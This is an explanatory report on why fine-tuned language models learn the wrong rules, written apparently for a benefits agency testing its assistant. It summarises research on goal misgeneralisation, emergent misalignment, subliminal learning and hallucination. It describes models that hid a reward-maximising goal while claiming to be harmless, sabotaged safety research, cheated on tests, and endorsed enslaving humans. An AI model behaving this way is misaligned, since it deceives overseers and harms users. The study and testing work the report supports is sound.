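Language models can learn to use grammar as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts derived from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The largest model gave the expected answer 94% of the time when a question used the usual pattern for its type, but only 40% of the time when it used another type's pattern. Replacing key words with their opposites should have changed the answer, but the model still gave the original one 93% of the time. The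 smaller models showed similar drops, so increasing model size did not fix the problem. Meaning still had some effect, since the largest model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time when the usual pattern was filled with random words.

The exercise used on these models was artificial, but the benefits archive could easily contain something similar. If every past question about appeals came through a web form that began "I disagree with the decision because", the assistant may have learned to recognise appeals by that opening. Someone who writes "they've stopped my money and it's wrong" would then get an answer about payment dates.

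### A capable agent with the wrong goal

A model that acts to reach a goal can go wrong in a more purposeful way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it touches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

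This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from reward hacking, in which a model behaves badly and earns a high reward. CoinRun rewarded exactly what the developers wanted, and the agent that ran past the coin earned nothing. A better reward would therefore not have helped. The agent needed to train on levels where running to the right did not lead to the coin.

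When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduced goal misgeneralisation by automating the choice of training levels, favouring those in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result.

A raw success rate can hide the fact that a model is using the wrong rule. In a replication called *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava, so it does not show that the agent was pursuing the coin. An agency should likewise ask how often an assistant using the wrong rule would give the right answer by luck.

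*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Gopher, an early large language model, was given ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then did well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something before answering", and Gopher behaved as if it had learned the second rule.

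In this definition, a goal is a way of summarising behaviour, so the model does not have to want anything or have a goal represented inside it. Shah and colleagues do require that the model could have done the intended task, because otherwise the failure would be one of ability. Gopher meets this requirement because it could clearly add 6 and 2.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) recreates the CoinRun set-up for a language model. The correct option in every multiple-choice training question was A. The answer key contained no mistakes, but the model learned to choose answers by position rather than correctness.

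### Earlier training can tip the choice

When several rules fit the last stage of training equally well, what the model learned earlier can determine which one it adopts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two copies of a model fine-tuned on identical conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on invented documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

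This extra stage of reading, between pretraining and fine-tuning, is called midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how well its effects last. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Some models had read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others about dispatchers who maximise profit. The team then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a model with the charter background followed the charter 90% of the time, and one with the profit background chose profit 92% of the time.

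The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. So a small share of examples that favour the wrong motive can weaken the intended one, just as a small share of corrective examples repaired the model in CoinRun. In the agency's case, 2% of the archive is 400 answers. If a busy office had told 400 people to ring the helpline when it should have told them to appeal, those answers could affect the model far more than their number suggests.

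The charter models described and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates whether or not their fine-tuning included the 2%. Asking them about their principles would therefore not have distinguished a model that usually followed the charter from one that usually broke it.

The evidence conflicts on how much midtraining achieves in realistic conditions. Li and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning and cut harmful actions in simulated office tasks from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Baines and colleagues found that the effects tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. The two studies used different methods, and Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match what the leading companies do. If a developer says that a model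 has read about good behaviour, there is reason to expect some effect, but the model's behaviour still needs to be tested.

Reinforcement learning can also select among habits a model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built an extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They fine-tuned a small model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B.

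Training had made the model answer as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses B, so the model refused B even though it had forgotten nothing. The researchers created this behaviour deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like it. But it shows that a model can score higher as training goes on and still fail completely at the same task under another label.

### Why a simple rule may win

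Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes mathematically when training data will favour a simple rule over a more accurate one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply it to AI safety. The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible setting of a network's parameters and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting explains the data.

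Accuracy and simplicity both affect how probable a solution is. With *n* training examples, a solution's probability is multiplied by *e* raised to the power of −*n* times its average loss, so even a tiny disadvantage in loss adds up. A simple solution also takes up a larger share of the parameter space, because its parameters can change a good deal without changing what the network does. As data accumulates, the share that still fits well enough shrinks for every solution, roughly as *n* raised to the power of −λ. Here λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity and is lower for simple solutions.

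Taking logarithms and subtracting one solution from the other gives the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable the simple solution is than the accurate one:

log-odds ≈ (complexity gap × ln *n*) − (loss gap × *n*)

The complexity gap is the accurate solution's λ minus the simple one's. The loss gap is the simple solution's average loss minus the accurate one's. A positive result favours the simple solution. With an invented complexity gap of 50 and loss gap of 0.001, the numbers are:

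| Training examples | 50 × ln *n* | 0.001 × *n* | Log-odds | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460.5 | 10 | +450.5 | Simple |
| 650,000 | 669.2 | 650 | +19.2 | Simple |
| 700,000 | 672.9 | 700 | −27.1 | Accurate |
| 1,000,000 | 690.8 | 1,000 | −309.2 | Accurate |

The two terms are equal when *n* / ln *n* is 50 / 0.001, or 50,000, which happens near 670,000 examples. The switch is abrupt. At 650,000 examples the simple solution is still about 200 million times more probable than the other solution, and by 700,000 the other solution is more probable by an even larger factor.

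A loss gap of 0.001 could arise if the simple rule does as well as the accurate one on 999 of every 1,000 examples and has a loss one point higher on the remaining one. If 2% of examples distinguished the rules in this way, the gap would be 0.02 and the crossover would fall to about 25,000 examples. If no example distinguishes them, the gap is zero, there is no crossover, and more data of the same kind makes the simple rule increasingly probable. A supplier whose archive contains no change in the savings limit therefore cannot solve the problem by collecting another million questions from the same years.

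This argument has important limits. The formula is asymptotic, meaning it describes the trend as *n* becomes very large and leaves out smaller terms, so it is not a forecast for a particular training run. It also concerns Bayesian inference, while developers train real networks by gradient descent, which need not find the most probable parameters. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment by Carroll and others as partial support. In that experiment, small networks trained on a regression task first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, much as the formula suggests.

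In that experiment, the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training data. Simplicity can therefore help as well as harm, and λ need not match what a person would call simple. The agency does not know either gap for its own assistant, and researchers disagree about whether safety assurance needs such a theory at all. For now, the formula is most useful as a prompt to look for an easy rule that gets nearly everything right and to ask how many training examples would have penalised it.

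### Testing where the rules disagree

A practical procedure that follows from these cases is to list the rules that fit the training data equally well, find a situation where they lead to different behaviour, and test the model there.

Langosco and colleagues tested their own explanation of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. The agent might have learned either to run right or to run to the wall at the end of every level, so they built levels in which it could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which ruled out the wall as its goal.

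The agency can do the same with savings. Suppose the guidance supplied with each archived question always gave the savings limit as 10,000, and always mentioned it before any other sum. At least three rules fit: use 10,000, use whatever limit the guidance gives for savings, or use the first sum in the guidance. A tester can write new guidance that begins with an earnings figure of 6,000 and then gives a savings limit of 12,000. The rules now lead to different answers:

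| Claimant's savings | Rule: use 10,000 | Rule: use the savings limit in the guidance | Rule: use the first sum in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |
| 11,000 | Not eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |
| 13,000 | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The claimants with 8,000 and 11,000 are enough to separate the three rules. The claimant with 13,000 is included because an assistant trained to please might tell everybody that they are eligible, which would give the same answers in the other two cases as reading the guidance properly. The tester should repeat each case with different wording, in case the assistant is reacting to a particular phrase. The tester should also judge the assistant by its decisions, because the ship experiment gives reason not to rely on its assurance that it always follows the latest guidance.

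Sometimes the agency must first decide which rule it wants. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. This was a mistake if the developers cared about shape rather than colour, but the training had never specified which mattered. Similarly, if an agency's guidance contradicts a recent court ruling, the agency has to decide which answer is right before it can assess the assistant's answer.

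The results apply only to the model tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning could alter which shortcuts a model used, so the agency should repeat the tests whenever the supplier retrains the assistant, even on the same data. It should also test the version that claimants will use. Suppliers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that compression tends to trade accuracy for simplicity.

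The procedure can distinguish only between rules that somebody thought to list, and this is its weak point. Caseworkers can help with the list because they know which features happened to occur together in past questions. But few people would have guessed that a network was relying on the hospital's token on an X-ray. Some training also affects behaviour far outside its subject, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broadly bad behaviour. A tester can partly make up for gaps in the list by taking questions that the assistant answers correctly and changing one detail that should not matter, such as the claimant's name, the order of the sentences or the date.

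The date is especially worth checking. Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model that improved on tasks marked 2025 when they trained it on those, but continued to do badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those, but it did as badly as before on the 2027 tasks. They had again planted the fault, but the agency can easily check for something similar by putting next year's date on a few hundred archived questions whose rules will stay the same and seeing whether any of the answers change.

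## Allowing for narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Putting next year's date on archived questions tests how the assistant handles benefits, but not whether training on benefits has changed its behaviour on everything else. Developers generally expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change little beyond how a model does that task. In February 2025, researchers reported an exception that surprised most of their colleagues.

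### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer in the training set consisted only of code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology.

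Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and was reasonably coherent, so gibberish didn't count.

The researchers trained several comparison models to find out what had caused the change. A model fine-tuned on similar code without the flaws did not become misaligned, which ruled out training on code alone as the cause. In the most informative comparison, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for a security flaw, for example for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

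The code was the same in both datasets, so it cannot explain the effect by itself. The datasets differed in how the assistant appeared to be treating the user. In the original data, it gave dangerous code to someone who had not asked for it and might not notice, whereas in the control it did what the user wanted. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. In the benefits case, a wrong answer labelled as an example for staff training could have a quite different effect from the same answer given to a claimant as real advice.

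Another comparison model had learned to comply with harmful requests through jailbreak fine-tuning, but it did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, while giving malicious answers to innocent ones. A safety test that only checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Whether misalignment appears can also depend on the format of the question. In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. They left that instruction out of the training data, but numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in a Python code template also raised the misalignment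 rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. The agency should therefore put some of its unrelated questions into the same web form as the archived ones.

Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. But a few bad examples may not be enough. Betley and colleagues cite work in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and in which a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it.

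### When developers did not intend it

Nobody would train a commercial assistant on nothing but sabotaged code, so the first experiment did not show whether ordinary development could have the same result. The Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which a model learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks, came much closer to normal practice. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study and directs the non-profit Truthful AI, discusses the Anthropic experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

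When a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this. It then replied that it aimed to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The deception was visible only in the reasoning. Evans considers such reasoning useful for detecting misalignment in current models but unreliable, because models do not always reveal their plans in it.

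The result has been harder to obtain outside Anthropic. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. In one version, they described the available cheats in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat under most settings, but broader misalignment was inconsistent and mostly rare.

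One of the most misaligned models in the study shows how much measured misalignment depends on the choice of test. The model had learned about the cheats from invented documents instead of the prompt, and its average misalignment rate across six tests was 12.8%. Its rate on the "Frame Colleague" test was 65%, which accounts for nearly 11 of those 12.8 points. Its rate on questions taken from the insecure-code study was only 2.5%, so someone who ran only those questions would have thought the model almost harmless.

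Some models learn to cheat without changing more broadly. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat often through reinforcement learning on a varied set of coding tasks, without documents or prompts describing the cheats, yet they showed essentially no misalignment on tests of character. Both models do become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. Cheating on coding tasks is therefore a reason to test a model more widely, but not enough to assume that it will behave badly elsewhere.

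One case at Anthropic arose outside any planned experiment on misalignment. AI companies keep unreleased "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer every request, including dangerous ones, so that staff can measure what the models could do without safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Evans, some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to have malicious or negative tendencies of their own, and the staff who used them to help develop new models had not realised this. In the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4, such behaviour was rare and usually consisted of expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so as to help users better.

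This complicates the result of the jailbreak control, in which training a model to comply did not make it broadly misaligned. The effect probably depends on how developers train for compliance. Examples in which the assistant sounds enthusiastic about a harmful request have produced much more misalignment than examples with neutral instructions. Adding questions about the character the developers want has reduced the misalignment.

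### Harmless facts and hidden signals

A person checking the insecure-code dataset could have found something wrong with each answer, but in other cases every item is harmless. Evans and colleagues assembled 90 individually harmless facts about a person, such as a taste in music, that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) includes facts of this kind, which imply a particular persona, among the training data known to cause emergent misalignment.

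Checking the facts individually would not help, because they identify a person only in combination. Suppose each fact is true of one person in ten and the facts are independent. One fact fits about 800 million of the world's 8 billion people. Ten facts together fit fewer than one person on average, because 8 billion divided by 10 to the power of 10 is 0.8.

Sometimes a reader could find no sign of the trait anywhere in the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything not in the right numerical format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers use the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student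 acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no meaningful connection to that trait.

Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. The team took a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and deleted 34 numbers with bad associations from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the control models. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for the controls.

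Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. It covers a teacher and student that start with identical parameters and take small training steps, and a tiny network illustrates the idea. The network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. Suppose that learning the trait raises the teacher's *a* by 0.2 and its *b* by 0.1. The student then imitates the teacher on an unrelated input, (1, −1), for which the teacher's output is now higher by:

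gap = (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.1

Taking half the squared gap as the loss, gradient descent changes each of the student's parameters by the step size times the gap times the corresponding input. With a step size of 0.5, *a* rises by 0.05 and *b* falls by 0.05. The student's *b* has moved the wrong way, but multiplying the two models' changes parameter by parameter and adding up the results gives a positive number:

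(0.2 × 0.05) + (0.1 × −0.05) = 0.005

This sum measures how far the student moved in the teacher's direction. It equals the step size times the square of the gap, so it is never negative, whatever the input. The teacher moved in the direction that reduced its loss on the trait, so the student's loss on the trait falls too, unless the gap is zero.

The argument fails if the models start from different parameters, because the gap between them then mostly reflects those differences. Consistent with this, traits in the experiments passed between models with the same starting point but generally not between unrelated ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did transmit traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, rather than training it on them, had no effect.

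This makes the origin of the data part of the agency's safety evidence. Subliminal learning from a misaligned model is not a concern if caseworkers wrote all 20,000 answers themselves. If the supplier had a model rewrite them in a friendlier tone, the agency should find out how that model behaved in tests and whether it shares a base model with the assistant.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model's persona shifts. During pretraining a model learns to continue text by many kinds of author, and later training gives it the settled character of a helpful assistant. If it is then trained on examples in which the assistant writes sabotaged code, training can fit those examples by making the assistant's character worse, which also affects its answers to unrelated questions. In support of this, OpenAI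 researchers found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the network, which unrelated questions then activated. Some of their reasoning models wrote that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

A second explanation, which can be combined with the first, is that being malicious in general is a simpler solution than being malicious only about code. Evans points out that pretraining data contains little resembling an assistant that sabotages Python programs but is ethical about everything else. Every example in the dataset concerns code, so "be malicious" and "be malicious about code" have the same loss, and the formula given earlier for simple and accurate rules favours the first because it is simpler.

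The third explanation is that the behaviour spreads as a side effect of optimisation. Gradient descent changes whichever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those also affect other behaviour. Training on new data can also overwrite earlier safety training, a form of catastrophic forgetting. This explanation doesn't require the model to have taken on a bad character.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested the persona explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after an introduction that called the speaker reckless and once after one that called the speaker careful. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four unrelated subjects,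 Nadaf summarised these differences as a subspace, defined by four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

Nadaf then removed this shared persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. For a single direction *u* of length 1, this means replacing the activity *h* with:

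*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

The subtraction removes the part of the activity that points along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, with no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results are good but not conclusive evidence that the fine-tuning used a structure that was already there. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the model from playing any bad adviser instead of breaking a link between narrow and broad misbehaviour. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. The results all come from one model, and the experiment does not show where the persona structure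 came from.

Work on a smaller model also suggests that different kinds of harmful training cause misalignment through some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the network's attention heads, which carry information between different parts of a text, by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs cut the financial model's misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%, while doing the same to random heads did not reduce it. This test used only nine prompts.

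The loss of safety training cannot be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no such training to lose. Side effects of fine-tuning may still contribute. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but the popular ones also caused some, and it's hard to see why good chemistry answers would suggest a malicious author. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that certain other features are less active in misaligned models, and that strengthening some of these can make the models behave well again. Training may therefore weaken a good character as well as strengthen a bad one.

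Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to teach a model risky financial advice without making it behave worse elsewhere. They varied how the step size changed during training, but no run learned the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the further the training loss fell, the more misaligned the model became. One would expect this if ordinary training reaches the broad solution more easily, although other methods might still find a narrow one. Betley and colleagues likewise concluded that simply stopping training early would not solve the problem.

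Someone judging a model's safety can use both explanations. The persona account is a reason to look for training data that implies something bad about the assistant, such as answers that mislead people who trust it. Even when the data seems good, the side-effects account is a reason to test the model again.

### How seriously to take the percentages

The 20% rate of misaligned answers in the original experiment comes from eight questions the researchers had selected. Nadaf notes that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Both figures are correct for their questions, but neither measures how often an ordinary user would get a misaligned answer.

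The grading matters just as much. In *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers in several ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the grading and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The threshold rule can make a large difference because a grader may use only a few round numbers. If it gives many answers exactly 30, changing "below 30" to "30 or below" moves all of them into the misaligned group.

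Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on crude toilet-related material, 4.5% did. A rate of 5% after training on bad advice might therefore have little to do with the advice being bad. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a grader may mistake a confused answer for a malicious one. The critics accept that such results justify monitoring and further investigation, but they object to treating them as proof of a particular motive or mechanism.

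Smaller and weaker models often show little of the effect. Betley and colleagues found it in about 50% of answers from GPT-4.1 but in almost none from weaker models, and Evans suggests that a weak model may not understand why undisclosed security flaws are bad. The most informative control, which uses the same insecure code but gives it an educational purpose, can also fail at smaller scales. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, so the expected drop in misalignment was missing and possibly reversed.

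A larger comparison found no clear relationship with size. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Their measure of change for each behaviour is:

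shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. Suppose a model was deceptive in 60% of cases before training and 77% after. The rate rose by 17 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the shift is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Qwen's design may have limited how much this fine-tuning method could change it. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the results do not show how much they would vary between runs.

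The same study found that the usual eight questions can understate the problem. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on one set of bad mathematics answers also produced a rate of zero, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. The eight questions were a fair guide to how much behaviour had changed overall, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed.

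Evans thinks a model that lies or sabotages work 5% of the time is unacceptable, so the exact rate hardly matters for safety. This view is reasonable once someone has shown that the behaviour is real, but the critics' results suggest that confirming it can take a lot of work when the rate is low.

### Testing again after every change

Any further training, however narrow or well meant, is a reason to repeat broad tests. Any safety tests the original developer ran were on the general-purpose model, before the supplier's two rounds of training. If the supplier trains the model on 500 more answers next spring to cover new rules, all test results from before then will be for a different model.

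The agency should ask for tests that put the same questions to the original model and to the assistant after each stage, with the same grader and thresholds. A grader that is too strict or lenient will then affect all the results in much the same way, so a change between stages will be easier to see. Most of the questions should be unrelated to benefits. The agency should score deception, bad advice, discrimination and flattery separately, and include a test of ordinary competence. If misaligned answers become more common, the supplier can fine-tune another copy on the same questions with carefully checked answers. If that copy changes just as much, the wrong answers in the archive are probably not the cause.

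Reading the training data is still worthwhile, but it cannot replace these tests, because a small amount of bad data is easy to miss and can matter later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a task whose tests a model could pass without getting the mathematics right. When just 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed such cheating, models learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. This share is much smaller than the 75% reported for insecure code, but the outcome is also different, since learning to cheat need not make a model malicious in general.

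In the agency's archive, 1% would be 200 answers. A reviewer who reads 100 answers chosen at random has a 37% chance of seeing none of them (0.99 to the power of 100), and would have to read about 300 to bring that below 5%. Even someone who read all 20,000 could approve every answer and miss a pattern that appears only when they are taken together. Suppose several thousand answers correctly tell claimants about a deadline or a penalty, but hardly any mention the right to appeal. An assistant trained on them might learn to discourage people from challenging decisions. The agency could check for this by counting how often the archive mentions appeals, then asking the assistant about disputes with a landlord, an employer or a bank to see whether it discourages people there too.

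## Telling lasting limitations from passing ones

Broad tests after every change take up caseworkers' time, so the agency will want to know which weaknesses to look for. Suppose a member of staff finds a 2023 list of warnings that language models invent facts, fall for cleverly worded messages, miscount the letters in words, cannot infer "B is A" from "A is B", and are hopeless at advanced mathematics. Some of these warnings still hold in late 2026 and others are badly out of date.

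One way to tell whether a limitation will last is to look at its cause. The next model will probably share a weakness that comes from an objective, a kind of data or a way of grading that developers still use. If the weakness came from the size or methods of earlier models, it may already be gone.

Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The last two words are the same in both, so a trigram model must make the same prediction, even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". On an equal mix of the two, it must be wrong at least half the time. More data would not have fixed this weakness,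 which came purely from the model's design, but a model that uses the whole sentence does not have it.

### Fabricated answers

Kalai and colleagues call a plausible falsehood a "hallucination". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They trace such answers to a cause in pretraining and to the way developers grade models afterwards.

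Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that was missing from its training data. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had shown that a model which predicts text well should fabricate some facts of this kind even under ideal conditions. They estimated how many by using Alan Turing's method for working out how much a sample has missed. If one in five of the birthdays in a large sample appeared only once, then about one in five of the next birthdays will be new. A base model can only guess at those, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in its training data is true.

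The 2025 paper extends this to other kinds of error by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose someone has to sort an equal mix of valid and invalid statements. Any language model can do this, by accepting a statement if the probability it gives to that statement is above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ about 2 × error rate in sorting

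A model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly therefore produces errors at least about 20% of the time. The full formula subtracts two corrections. One is small when each question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The other is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the data. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them.

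This result covers base models, and later training can change the behaviour. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never fabricates by giving it a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Developers could train a language model to admit ignorance more often, but the usual way of grading models discourages it.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, as it was under the supplier's satisfaction scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but might still have scored it below a reasonable-looking answer that contained a fabrication.

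They propose a penalty, stated in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, an answer then earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 0.75/0.25, which is 3 points (the paper gives 2, but this is a slip). The table shows what an answer earns on average at different levels of confidence:

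| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues would ideally set the penalty according to the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the application. The agency has only one application, so it can set the penalty this way. If caseworkers think a wrong answer about an appeal deadline does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for those questions should be 90%.

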